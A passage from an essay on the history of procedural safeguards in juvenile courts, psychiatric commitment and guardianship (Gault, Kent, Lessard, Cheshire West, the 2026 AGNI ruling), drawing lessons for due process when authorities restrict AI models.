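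The courts also lacked the expertise that the theory promised. According to figures the U.S. Supreme Court later collected, only 213 of the country's 2,987 juvenile judges did the job full-time. Half the judges had no undergraduate degree, and a fifth were not members of the bar. Between 80 and 90 per cent had no access to a psychologist or psychiatrist.

### Morris Kent's transfer to an adult court

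In September 1961, police in Washington arrested 16-year-old Morris Kent after an intruder robbed and raped a woman in her flat. They had matched his fingerprints to some found there. The juvenile court could hold him only until he was 21. If it transferred him to an adult court, he could face a death sentence.

Kent's lawyer opposed a transfer and asked for a hearing. He also asked to see the file that court staff had kept on Kent since putting him on probation at 14, and he offered to prove that Kent could recover with hospital treatment. The judge ignored all of this. He ordered the transfer without speaking to Kent, his parents or his lawyer, and said he had made the "full investigation" that the statute required. A jury found Kent not guilty of rape by reason of insanity but convicted him of housebreaking and robbery, and the trial judge gave him a sentence of 30 to 90 years.

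In *Kent v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Kent's transfer from juvenile court to adult court was invalid. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that Kent should have had a hearing, even an informal one, and that his lawyer should have seen the file. He also wrote that the judge should have given reasons specific enough for another court to review.

The appeals court had thought that a lawyer in juvenile court should supply helpful information and not challenge the staff's reports. Fortas replied that challenging a doubtful report was the lawyer's job, because court staff can be wrong. The judge could consult the staff privately but could not rely on secret information.

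Fortas based the decision on a Washington, D.C., statute, read in light of the Constitution, so it did not directly bind the states. He also wrote that a child might be getting "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's protections nor the care meant to replace them.

### A telephone call in Arizona

On the morning of June 8, 1964, the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, took 15-year-old Gerald Gault and his friend Ronald Lewis into custody. A neighbour, Mrs. Cook, had complained about an obscene telephone call. Gerald was already on probation because he had been with a boy who stole a wallet. His parents were at work, and nobody notified them. His mother found out that evening, after sending his older brother to look for him.

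The judge held a hearing the next afternoon in his chambers. That day a probation officer named Flagg filed a petition describing Gerald as a delinquent who needed the court's protection. Flagg did not say in the petition what Gerald had done or show it to the family. Mrs. Cook did not come. Nobody took an oath or made a record. The judge questioned Gerald, said he would think about it, and sent him back to the detention home for two or three more days.

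At a second hearing on June 15, Gerald's mother asked for Mrs. Cook to come and identify which boy had done the talking. The judge said Mrs. Cook did not have to be there. He never spoke to her, and Flagg had done so only once, by telephone. The judge then committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until he turned 21, unless he was released sooner. Gerald faced up to six years there for a call that could have brought an adult a fine of $5 to $50 or up to two months in jail.

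Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, so Gerald's parents applied for habeas corpus, in which a court decides whether it is lawful to hold someone. At the August hearing, witnesses had to recall what Gerald had said in June. His parents remembered him saying that he had only dialled the number and that Ronald had done the talking. Flagg remembered a confession at the first hearing but not at the second. The judge remembered a partial confession at both, and had based his decision on it. He had also taken into account an accusation from two years earlier that Gerald had stolen a baseball glove, which had never been heard in court for lack of evidence.

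These failures would matter even to someone who cared only about reforming delinquents. If Ronald made the remarks, Arizona was reforming the wrong boy.

### What the Supreme Court required

In *In re Gault* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Arizona had denied Gerald due process. Fortas again wrote for the majority.

| Safeguard | What Gerald received | What the Court required |
|---|---|---|
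| Notice | A spoken explanation the night before; later, a one-sentence note with a date | Written notice of the specific allegations, early enough to prepare |
| Lawyer | None, and no advice about the right to one | Advice about the right, and a free lawyer if the family cannot pay |
| Witnesses | No complainant and no oaths | Sworn witnesses whom the child's side can cross-examine, unless there is a valid confession |
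| Silence | Questions from the officer and the judge, without a warning | Protection against self-incrimination |
| Transcript | None | Undecided |
| Reasons | A bare finding that he was delinquent | Undecided |
| Appeal | None | Undecided |

The decision covered only the hearing at which a judge decides whether a child is delinquent, and only if the child could be sent to an institution. Fortas did not address what the police do beforehand or how the judge chooses a treatment afterwards.

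Arizona had defended each omission as a kindness. Its courts argued that vague notice kept a child's disgrace private. Fortas answered that the family would hear the details at the hearing anyway, when it was too late to prepare. The Arizona judges also thought a probation officer could protect the child's interests. But Flagg, the probation officer in Gerald's case, had filed the petition and given evidence against him, and he also ran the detention home.

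Arizona's last argument was that confessing is the first step towards reform, so nobody should tell a child that he may stay silent. Fortas cited two sociologists who thought that a child who confesses to a kindly official and is then punished sternly will feel tricked and resist the people trying to help him. Blitzman, a juvenile judge in Massachusetts, later connected *Gault* with the idea that courts need to both be fair and appear fair. Experiments on how people react to being heard can test part of this claim.

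Children's confessions are also unreliable. In one case Fortas described, New York police got two 12-year-old boys to confess in detail to attacking two elderly women, one of whom died. One of the boys had been in the locked ward of a mental hospital when the attacks happened.

Fortas's best figures on mistakes also came from New York, where most accused children had lawyers. In 1965–66, judges there dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 cases against boys and 306 of 1,051 against girls, more than a fifth of the total, because nobody had proved the facts. Some of those children had probably done what their accusers said, but a court that did not test the evidence would have gone on to treat many of them for something nobody could show they had done.

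Fortas's figures on repeat offenders are less useful because he had none from a more formal court to compare them with. About two thirds of the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the police referred to Washington's juvenile court had been there before. He reasonably concluded that nobody could assume informal courts reduced crime.

Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Gerald had not had due process but wanted a different list of safeguards. He would have required notice, a lawyer and a written record, and postponed a decision on the rest until later judges could use the records to see how these hearings worked and what else they needed. The majority required cross-examination but did not decide whether hearings needed a transcript, although Fortas admitted that a judge without one may have to testify about his own hearing, as Gerald's judge did. Harlan's list is a better starting point for a new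 kind of official power, such as restriction orders on AI models, because the record will help to show what is missing if the list turns out to be too short.

In 1970 the Court also required judges to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a child had broken the law, as in an adult trial. Before then, it had often been enough that the child probably had.

### The case against formal hearings

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Gault*, argued that a juvenile court aims to correct a condition while a criminal court aims to convict and punish, and that rules designed for criminal trials would turn juvenile proceedings into criminal prosecutions. He recalled James Guild, a 12-year-old whom New Jersey hanged for murder in the nineteenth century after an ordinary jury trial, a process Stewart described as "all very constitutional."

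Guild's case shows that a fair trial does not make a cruel law humane, but it is a weak argument against giving children notice or lawyers, since neither caused the hanging. Stewart's argument was stronger for children who had committed no crime, such as truants or those with trouble at home, because cross-examining witnesses is a poor way to decide who should look after a neglected child. By the estimates Harlan cited, these children made up between 26 and 48 per cent of those in the juvenile courts.

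His fear that formal courts would become harsher also has some support. Clarke and Koch's *Juvenile Court* studied two courts in North Carolina in 1975 and 1976. The courts were taking fewer children with minor offences and records, and were becoming more punitive towards the rest. But many people had by then lost faith in treatment for young offenders, which could explain the change even without *Gault*.

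The argument against formality won in 1971. The authorities in Philadelphia said that Joseph McKeiver, aged 16, was one of 20 or 30 youths who had taken 25 cents from three teenagers. Two of the three testified, and *Juvenile Courts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, called their testimony weak and inconsistent. McKeiver had a lawyer, but the judge refused him a jury, found him delinquent and put him on probation.

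In *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court decided six to three that the Constitution did not entitle McKeiver to a jury in juvenile court. Justice Harry Blackmun, whose opinion only three other justices joined, reasoned mainly that a court can find facts accurately without a jury and that a jury might turn the hearing into a full contest between opponents. He admitted that juvenile courts had been a grave disappointment but was reluctant to give up on them. Justice Brennan, who voted with Blackmun in McKeiver's case, thought that letting the public watch could serve some of the purposes of a jury.

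Blackmun's first reason is a good one, but it does not apply to the safeguards in *Gault*. Judges decide facts without a jury in many kinds of cases, but a child who does not know what he is accused of cannot answer the charge, and a judge cannot answer it for him. A jury is also a larger burden than a one-page notice, because it takes a dozen people away from their jobs. McKeiver's lawyer could question the two victims, whereas Gerald never had a chance to question Mrs. Cook.

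His second reason holds only as long as the courts protect children. The Juvenile Law Center, a legal charity in Philadelphia, argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that Pennsylvania had since removed the protective features from its juvenile law, and that *McKeiver* no longer had a foundation. An authority that is allowed lighter procedure in exchange for helping should lose that allowance if it does not help. Some lower courts had begun to accept a similar principle by 1967, suggesting that a child who was getting no treatment could challenge his detention.

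The same bargain could arise with AI models. A regulator might reasonably ask a provider to discuss a flaw informally, without lawyers, if the only aim is to fix it. The provider will regret its openness if the regulator later uses those discussions to fine the provider. If a fine is possible, the regulator should say so before the first meeting.

### Whether children got lawyers, and whether lawyers helped

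Lawyers may have little effect in a court that does not want them. Around the time of *Gault*, the National Council of Juvenile Court Judges ran a project, funded by the Ford Foundation, that provided lawyers for poor children. *In Search of Juvenile Justice*, by Lefstein, Stapleton and Teitelbaum, used material from the project to examine how courts were carrying out *Gault*.

The project also produced an experiment, in which Stapleton and Teitelbaum (*In Defense of Youth*, 1972) randomly assigned children in the juvenile courts of two cities either to a group that got the project's lawyers or to a comparison group. Without random assignment, a study may find that children with lawyers do worse simply because lawyers tend to appear in the most serious cases.

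The lawyers helped their clients in one city but not in the other. Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that a lawyer's effect depends largely on how the court structures its hearings and whether its staff are willing and able to adapt to someone who argues with them. That is plausible, but the experiment could not prove it, because the researchers assigned children at random only within each court, and two courts can differ in many ways besides their hearings. Teitelbaum had also worked as one of the project's lawyers, though random assignment makes it harder for a researcher's hopes to affect the result.

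Barry Feld, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, compared court data from six states in the 1980s. In three of them, nearly half or more of the children had no lawyer, including many whom judges removed from their homes or locked up. Children with lawyers also received harsher treatment than those without, even after he allowed for differences in their charges and records.

Feld's result has several possible explanations. Judges may appoint a lawyer when they already expect to lock a child up. They may feel freer to be severe once they have followed the rules, or resent a lawyer who takes up their time. Some of the lawyers may have been bad at the job. Feld could not tell these explanations apart, because the lawyers were not assigned at random.

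Children's access to lawyers has remained uneven. In the early 2000s, as many as 80 to 90 per cent of children in some places gave up their right to a lawyer, often without understanding what they were giving up. In 2017 the National Juvenile Defender Center, now called the Gault Center, found that only 11 states provided a lawyer for every accused child regardless of family income. This count is based on state laws and does not measure how many children actually had a lawyer. More recent figures are hard to find. NORC's *Youth Defense Delivery Systems and Associated Outcomes*, a study of how states provide lawyers for children, first had to identify the places that report whether a child had one.

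A legislature that gives AI providers a right to answer an order could run into the same problem. If officials treat the answer as a nuisance, they will hear the provider without changing the decision. It would help to count from the start how often officials change an order after hearing from the provider, because half a century after *Gault* nobody knows how many American children have a lawyer in juvenile court.

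### Good intentions and factual error

The argument against informal courts holds even if every official acts in good faith. An official who wants to help still has to find out what happened, including whether Gerald or Ronald was speaking on the telephone. Good intentions may even make him less careful, since someone who thinks his decision can only do good has little reason to check it. American courts later used similar reasoning to limit psychiatric commitment.

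The argument also applies to safety officials. The Department of War may have been sincere in its mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch off Claude during operations, but it still needed to hear Anthropic's answer.

But *Gault* was about a 15-year-old who could have spent six years in an institution and could not defend himself without help. An AI provider risks money and customers, and it would be hard to justify giving a large one a free lawyer. Protection against self-incrimination does not carry over, because American law gives it to people and not to companies. Notice and a chance to challenge the evidence carry over best, since they are useful whenever officials may have the facts wrong, however rich the other side is.

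In one respect, an authority that restricts an AI model has a weaker excuse for omitting procedural safeguards than Arizona had. Gerald's judge could claim that the Industrial School would be good for Gerald. An authority that withdraws a model acts against the provider's interests to protect the public, so it cannot claim that the provider has nothing to defend itself against. It needs another reason to skip the hearing, such as an emergency.

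## How is protective power over adults limited in psychiatry and guardianship?

Until the 1970s, many American states confined adults in mental hospitals with hardly more procedure than Arizona gave Gerald Gault. The states claimed to act as guardians (*parens patriae*), as they had with children. The founders of the juvenile courts had argued that a child has no right to liberty because somebody always decides where he lives, but that argument did not apply to adults. *Gault* also gave patients' lawyers a precedent to use against the states.

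### Commitment to a mental hospital

On October 29, 1971, two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, and took her to a mental health centre in Milwaukee. A judge then extended her detention and appointed doctors to examine her, without telling her. She found a lawyer herself. After a hearing in late November, the judge committed her for another 30 days and gave no reason except that she was mentally ill. The hospital soon let her go home, but the judge kept renewing the order.

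In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), three federal judges found Wisconsin's commitment procedure unconstitutional. They required notice, a first hearing within 48 hours, a full hearing within about two weeks, a lawyer, and proof beyond reasonable doubt that the person was ill and dangerous. Anyone seeking to commit someone also had to show why milder measures, such as outpatient treatment or care by relatives, were unsuitable. Lawyers call this the principle of the least restrictive alternative. The U.S. Supreme Court twice set the judgment aside on technical grounds, but the lower court reinstated it in 1976.

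Scheduled reviews may not protect a patient if the court asks only whether the patient is still ill, because it could then confirm the detention indefinitely. Kenneth Donaldson's case shows why the court also needs to ask whether the patient is dangerous and could live safely outside. Donaldson's father had him committed in Florida in 1957, and the state hospital held him for almost 15 years with little treatment. He was not dangerous, and a halfway house and an old college friend offered to take him in, but the superintendent refused. Donaldson repeatedly asked courts for his release without success. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with willing help.

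In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him after he threatened her. Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, because he reasoned that a person facing confinement should not bear half the risk of a mistake. He also rejected the stricter criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

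Suppose that wrongly confining someone does k times as much harm as wrongly leaving them free, and that p is the chance that they need confinement. Confining them does less expected harm than leaving them free only if p > k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, 75 per cent if wrongful confinement is three times as bad, and 95 per cent if it is 19 times as bad. Courts do not attach percentages to their standards, but Burger in effect chose a k above one and well below the one implied by the criminal standard.

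He gave two reasons for not requiring a higher standard of proof. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and people who needed treatment would then go without. He also thought doctors and relatives would notice and correct a mistaken commitment. Donaldson's 15 years of confinement count strongly against the second reason. The first also applies to AI models, since tests of a model's dangers are often inconclusive. But an authority that relies on it is asking the provider to bear the consequences of the authority's ignorance, which is easier to accept for a short restriction than for a permanent one.

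In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the Supreme Court required procedure even for a man who was already locked up. Larry Jones, a convicted robber in Nebraska, had set his mattress on fire in solitary confinement and burned himself badly. The state moved him to a mental hospital on the word of one doctor or psychologist, as a statute allowed. Justice White reasoned that a conviction for robbery does not entitle the state to label a man mentally ill and subject him to compulsory behaviour treatment. Before such a transfer, a prisoner must get:

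- written notice that the prison is considering it;
- a hearing, after enough time to prepare, at which he learns the evidence and can answer it;
- a chance to call witnesses and question the other side's, unless there is good reason to refuse;
- an independent decision-maker, who may work for the prison or the hospital;
- a written statement of the evidence and the reasons;
- competent, independent help;
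- notice of all these rights.

Four justices would have required a free lawyer. Justice Powell, whose vote they needed, thought a psychiatrist or other mental health professional who was independent of the prison might help a prisoner as well as a lawyer could.

### A doctor in place of a judge

In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a year before *Vitek*, the Court accepted far weaker safeguards for children. Georgia let parents place a child in a state mental hospital if the superintendent agreed. One of the children in the case had entered hospital at six because his parents could not control him. Another, a ward of the state, had lived in seven foster homes by the time he was seven.

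Burger held that such an admission required neither a judge's approval nor a formal hearing. A staff doctor could be the "neutral factfinder" if he looked into the child's background, interviewed the child and was free to refuse admission. An equally independent reviewer had to reassess the need for treatment periodically.

Burger reasoned that parents usually act for their children's good, and that whether a child needs hospital treatment is a medical question, which a judge is no better placed to answer than a doctor. He thought a hearing would set parent against child, might deter parents from seeking help, and would take psychiatrists away from their patients. He also doubted that a hearing would protect anyone, since studies had found that the average commitment hearing lasted between 3.8 and 9.2 minutes.

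Justice Brennan, joined by two others, agreed that parents could have a child admitted without a prior hearing but wanted one soon afterwards. By then the family has already separated, so a hearing can no longer deter the parents from seeking admission. He objected more strongly to the majority's reasoning about state wards, which assumed that a government agency would look after a child's interests as a parent would. On that reasoning, Brennan wrote, criminal trials would be unnecessary because prosecutors are not supposed to charge innocent people.

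In *Vitek*, White drew the opposite lesson from the difficulty of psychiatry, arguing that hearings should test diagnoses because they are subtle. The two cases are compatible only if the doctor in *Parham* is neutral. Prison officials had reasons to want Jones out of the prison, whereas a hospital doctor with a full ward has little to gain from admitting another child. An independent technical institute could fill the doctor's role for an AI model if it could veto a restriction. Nothing in the accounts of the Fable 5 order suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had that power.

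### Hearings that change nothing

A four-minute hearing leaves no time to test a diagnosis. Burger treated this as a reason to do without hearings, but it could equally be a reason to hold better ones. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist Norman Poythress tested whether better-prepared lawyers would help. He taught lawyers who represented people facing commitment about the unreliability of psychiatric diagnosis and showed them how to cross-examine a psychiatrist about it. He then compared their work in court with that of untrained lawyers.

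The lawyers learned the techniques in training but did not use them, and their clients fared no better. One told Poythress, in effect, that the material was interesting but that these people were sick and somebody had to do something with them. The study was small, and the lawyers may also have held back because they expected the judges to disapprove. That explanation would fit Stapleton and Teitelbaum's experiment in juvenile courts, where lawyers helped in one city but not in the other.

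Poythress's finding points to a problem that training cannot solve. A lawyer who has privately decided that his client should lose acts as a second judge, and his presence makes the hearing look fairer than it is. The remedy is a clear duty to argue for what the client wants. Later guardianship laws include such a duty.

### Europe and the patient who did not object

European law on psychiatric commitment starts from *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). Frits Winterwerp entered a psychiatric hospital in 1968, and Dutch courts renewed his detention year after year without hearing him or a representative. The European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for confining someone as mentally ill. Objective medical evidence must show a real disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to justify confinement, and the confinement must end when the disorder no longer justifies it. Under the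 last condition, a lawful detention can become unlawful if the patient's condition improves, so the patient needs access to a court at reasonable intervals.

*Winterwerp* helped patients whom the state had formally detained, but not H.L., an autistic Englishman who could not speak. He had spent over 30 years in Bournewood Hospital before moving in with paid carers in 1994. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre, and staff took him back to the hospital. Because he did not resist, the doctors admitted him as an "informal" patient without using any legal powers, but they would have stopped him if he had tried to leave. At first they also kept his carers away, in case he wanted to go home with them. He did not return home until December.

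Britain's highest court allowed H.L.'s admission under an old rule that doctors may do what is necessary for someone who cannot consent. In *H.L. v. United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It objected that no rules set out who could propose such an admission, on what grounds, after what medical assessment or for how long, and that nobody represented H.L. The court did not question the doctors' good faith, but the hospital's staff had taken full control of him solely on their own judgment. Because H.L. did not resist the staff, he also lacked the access to a tribunal that a resisting patient would have had.

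### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which took effect in England and Wales in 2009. They apply to adults in hospitals and care homes who lack the mental capacity to consent to their care. They separate the people who provide the care from those who authorise the confinement:

1. The home or hospital asks the local council for an authorisation. In urgent cases it may authorise itself for seven days.
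2. The council sends at least two assessors, one of them a doctor. They check, among other things, whether the person lacks capacity and whether the confinement is in the person's best interests and proportionate.
3. If the person meets all the conditions, the council can authorise the confinement for up to a year. It can attach conditions, such as more trips outside.
4. The person gets a representative, often a relative, who can ask for a review or take the case to the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about adults who lack capacity.

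The separation is incomplete, since the council often arranges and pays for the care it is judging. But an authorisation expires and somebody has to justify a new one, whereas the proposed AI shutdown bill sets no time limit.

The safeguards did not define a deprivation of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court supplied what its judges called an acid test. Anyone who could not consent, was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave had lost their liberty, however pleasant the home and however content they seemed. As Lady Hale put it, "a gilded cage is still a cage". Applications in England rose from about 14,000 in the year before the ruling to nearly 138,000 in the year after, and they kept rising. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* gives these figures for two later years, each ending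 in March:

| England | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications completed | 323,870 | 353,935 |
| Closed without any assessment | 162,655 | 178,140 |
| Not granted after a full assessment | 4,315 | 3,975 |
| Still waiting at the end of the year | 123,790 | 118,850 |
| Standard (non-urgent) applications completed within the legal limit of 21 days | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Average time to completion | 144 days | 126 days |

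Councils received 364,900 applications in 2024–25 and missed the deadline in almost four out of five standard cases. Half of the completed applications closed without an assessment, probably in many cases because the person had died or moved. About 121,000 people were waiting at any time and councils completed about 970 applications a day, which implies a wait of 125 days, almost exactly the average the Department of Health and Social Care reported. A stricter deadline would not shorten the wait unless councils also worked faster or had fewer people to assess.

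Councils granted 97.5 per cent of the applications they fully assessed, and the refusals include people who died or whose circumstances changed. Assessors may be approving requests with little scrutiny, or care homes may be applying only when they have good grounds. The approval rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it doesn't identify cases where an assessor approved the placement but made the home loosen its rules.

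Wales had the same problem. According to Nation.Cymru's *Care delays left people unlawfully deprived of their liberty in Wales*, inspectors found that councils completed only 37 per cent of standard assessments on time in the year to March 2026. Many urgent authorisations expired before an assessor came, so homes kept confining people without legal authority. Two councils, Blaenau Gwent and Caerphilly, met the deadline in over 90 per cent of cases, while Merthyr Tydfil had yet to assign 74 per cent of its applications to an assessor. All the councils work under the same law, so the gap must come from staffing, management or caseload.

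### The end of the acid test

On June 2, 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). The case arose because Northern Ireland's health minister wanted a new code of practice under which people who lacked the legal capacity to decide where to live could still consent to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes the justices' remark that the question put to them concerned only this kind of consent, but the court also rejected the acid test from *Cheshire West*.

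In their view, the Strasbourg judges had always weighed a person's whole situation, including the type, length and effects of the restrictions. The justices found that *Cheshire West* had gone wrong in several ways:

- It treated supervision and control as enough to settle the matter.
- It ignored whether the person complied or objected.
- It ignored whether the person lived in an ordinary home.
- It counted limits that came from the person's own disability.
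- It ignored the purpose of the restrictions.
- It assumed that someone without legal capacity can never validly consent.

The UK Supreme Court held that a basic awareness of one's living arrangements can be enough for consent, if the person can show whether they are happy with them. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

The early rulings under the new test come from the lower courts. *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a review by the law firm Weightmans, describes the first, about a woman called P. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* covers the second. Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, covers the other two in *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) and *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026).

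| Person | Restrictions | Valid consent? | Deprived of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, born in 2001 | Locked outer doors; leaves only with one-to-one support | Unclear; she told different people different things | Yes |
| AR, aged 25 | Continuous supervision; limited access to the community; staff physically redirect him when necessary | No | No |
| BM, aged 16 | Constant watch by at least three staff; locked doors and windows; restraint as a last resort | No | No |
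| PK and MK, twins aged 18 | One-to-one supervision; locked outer doors; sensors for seizures | No | No |

BM lives under tighter restrictions than P, but only P keeps the safeguards. The judge in BM's case thought that BM needed this much support wherever he lived and regarded the placement as home. P's grandmother wanted her back and said that P wanted it too. That difference is a sensible reason to give P more protection. But a care home manager, who first decides whether to ask the council for an authorisation, would have found these results hard to predict. The people providing the care have therefore regained some of the control they lost through H.L.'s case.

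Consent, the issue that brought the case to the Supreme Court, made no difference in the last three rulings. None of the four young people could validly consent, but the judges still found no deprivation of liberty, largely because the restrictions were protective and the setting resembled a home. The purpose of a restriction now partly determines whether the person gets any safeguards against it, which is much the same argument Arizona made about Gerald Gault.

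The ruling has a good defence because over 100,000 people are in the queue, and the case of a contented resident in a flat delays that of someone desperate to leave. Equating life at home with a prison cell is also odd. The defence is weakest for people who comply because objecting has never achieved anything. H.L. did not object either, but he would probably still count as deprived of his liberty because he was in a hospital, away from carers who wanted him home.

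Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reported. The charities fear that people outside the scheme will lose independent reviews, advocates and the chance to go to court. The judges in these first cases tried to replace some of this protection. AR's council offered to pay for an independent advocate for 12 months, and the twins' case ended only once the judge knew that both had been referred for advocacy under a general social care law. AR's judge declined to fix a date for a further hearing, so someone will have to bring any new dispute to court.

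According to 39 Essex Chambers, nobody can appeal the June ruling to Strasbourg because it did not decide any particular person's rights. A resident who loses under the new test could still bring her own case. New legislation does not look close. Parliament passed a replacement scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but successive governments delayed it. England's care regulator, the CQC, noted in *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2023/24* that councils therefore still had to handle every standard authorisation. According to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*, ministers have promised more guidance and told practitioners to avoid "superficial or rushed assessments", but have announced no plans to legislate in response to the ruling.

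The dispute matters for any authority that must provide safeguards only above some threshold. If a regulator must hold a hearing before an "order" but not before a "request", it has a reason to make requests. The US government made a request when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A simple threshold catches too many cases, as the English figures show, but it leaves officials less room to decide that the safeguards do not apply.

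### Guardianship

Commitment determines where a person lives, while guardianship gives someone else the power to make the person's decisions, sometimes about everything from medical treatment to marriage. A relative usually asks the court for guardianship, but hospitals, nursing homes and social services also do. Some petitioners have interests of their own, such as getting a bill paid or freeing a bed.

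The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, rewrote its guardianship act in 2017. Only a few states have adopted it, but it sets out the modern procedure clearly:

1. Anyone interested in the adult's welfare may petition, and so may the adult. The petition must list the less restrictive alternatives that the petitioner has tried or considered.
2. The adult must receive notice in person. Without it, the court cannot appoint a guardian.
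3. A visitor appointed by the court interviews the adult, explains the case and reports to the judge.
4. The adult has a lawyer, in every case or at least where the adult asks or the judge sees a need. States can choose between these versions.
5. At a hearing, which the adult should normally attend, the petitioner must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the adult cannot meet essential needs, even with support, and that nothing less restrictive would work.
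6. The judge gives the guardian only the powers the adult's needs require.
7. The guardian reports to the court at least once a year, and the adult can ask the court to end the arrangement.

The guardian should decide as the adult would have decided, unless that would cause unreasonable harm. If nobody can tell what the adult would have wanted, the guardian decides based on the adult's best interests.

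The words "even with support" refer to supported decision-making, in which an adult chooses people to explain her options and then makes the decision herself. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome, worked in a thrift shop and wanted to live with its owners. Her mother and stepfather sought a guardianship that would have let them decide where she lived, and she spent months in group homes. In 2013 a judge made the shop's owners her guardians for one year so they could help her learn to make her own decisions.

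Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and states must give them the support they need to use it. Safeguards must ensure that any measures affecting their use of legal capacity respect their will and preferences, avoid conflicts of interest, last as short a time as possible and are regularly reviewed by an independent body. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must abolish substitute decision-making. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on the person's best interests.

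Canada and Australia had declared when they joined the convention that they read it as allowing substitute decisions as a last resort. Many psychiatrists also reject the committee's reading. Their hardest example is a person whose present wishes threaten everything else he values, such as a man giving away his savings during a manic episode. The committee can reply that a supporter should follow the man's settled will instead of his passing preference, but somebody then has to decide, against his protests, which wish is the settled one. That is a substitute decision even if it is called support.

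The committee's criticism applies more strongly to ordinary practice. Courts have often appointed guardians for people like Jenny Hatch, who could have made decisions with help, and it is much easier to take away someone's rights than to notice later that the reason for doing so is gone. The uniform act is probably the better compromise, provided that judges ask for evidence about the alternatives. If they accept a line in the petition saying that none would work, the requirement adds paperwork without limiting guardianship.

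### Whose wishes the advocate follows

A lawyer for someone who may lack capacity can argue for what the client wants or for what the lawyer thinks is good for the client. Under the uniform act, the lawyer must try to find out the client's wishes and argue for them. A lawyer who cannot find them out must argue for the least restrictive result consistent with the client's interests.

In most of these hearings, the petitioner, the doctors and the judge are already considering the client's best interests. If her lawyer does the same, nobody argues for what she wants, and the judge never learns how strong her case is. The usual objection is that a lawyer who argues for a confused client's wishes may help her win something that harms her, but the judge can still refuse what she asks for.

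The singer Britney Spears spent more than 13 years under a conservatorship, California's name for this kind of arrangement. In 2008 the court refused to let her hire the lawyer she wanted, citing medical evidence that she lacked the capacity to choose one. In June 2021 she told a judge that she had not known she could ask for the arrangement to end. She got a lawyer of her choice in July, and the judge ended the conservatorship in November. Her case can't prove that choosing her own lawyer sooner would have ended the conservatorship sooner, but it shows that a right to request a review does little for someone who does not know about it. If an order expires unless the authority justifies it again, the person does not need to know about that right for the order to be reviewed.

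In the English case *AJ v A Local Authority* (2015), AJ, an elderly woman with dementia, objected to living in a care home. Her official representative under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, her niece's husband, thought she should stay and did not take her case to court. The judge held that the council should not have appointed someone it had reason to think would not challenge the placement. A representative must help a person who wants to challenge her confinement, even if he expects the challenge to fail.

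An AI provider can instruct its lawyers and dismiss them if they disobey, so it does not need this protection. The protection would matter for anyone who cannot choose or instruct a representative, which could include scattered users and, on some views, the AI system itself.

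## Does procedure improve decisions, and what does it cost?

A four-minute commitment hearing costs money and probably corrects few mistakes. People who want more procedure usually expect it to reduce error, make decisions easier to accept, and restrain officials who would abuse their power, but these benefits don't always occur together. A hearing can leave the loser satisfied without making the decision more accurate, and it can expose an abuse while frustrating everyone involved.

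### Accuracy

Nobody has randomly chosen which companies get a hearing before a restriction order and then counted the mistakes. The closest experiments concern lawyers for people with little money. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied 207 disputes over unemployment benefits in the Boston area. In most, the state had refused benefits and the claimant was appealing. An administrative law judge would decide each case from scratch. A lottery selected 78 claimants to be offered free help from supervised Harvard law students, and the other 129 got no offer.

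Claimants with an offer won in 76 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the others. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The evidence of delay was clearer. Cases with an offer took about 53 days from the first interview to the decision, compared with 37 for the rest. Claimants whom the state had wrongly refused got no money while they waited, so the offer may have left some of them worse off.

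Greiner and Pattanayak suggested several explanations. The people who called the clinic may have been unusually capable, the issues may have been simple, or the judges may have made it easy for claimants to speak for themselves. Some people without an offer also found help elsewhere, which made the two groups more alike.

The experiment compared hearings with more and less legal help, so it cannot show how much difference a hearing itself makes, but one result is suggestive. Among claimants whom the state had refused and who got no offer, 65 per cent won once a neutral judge heard their case. They had chosen to appeal, so their cases were probably better than average, and some may have won on evidence the first official never saw.

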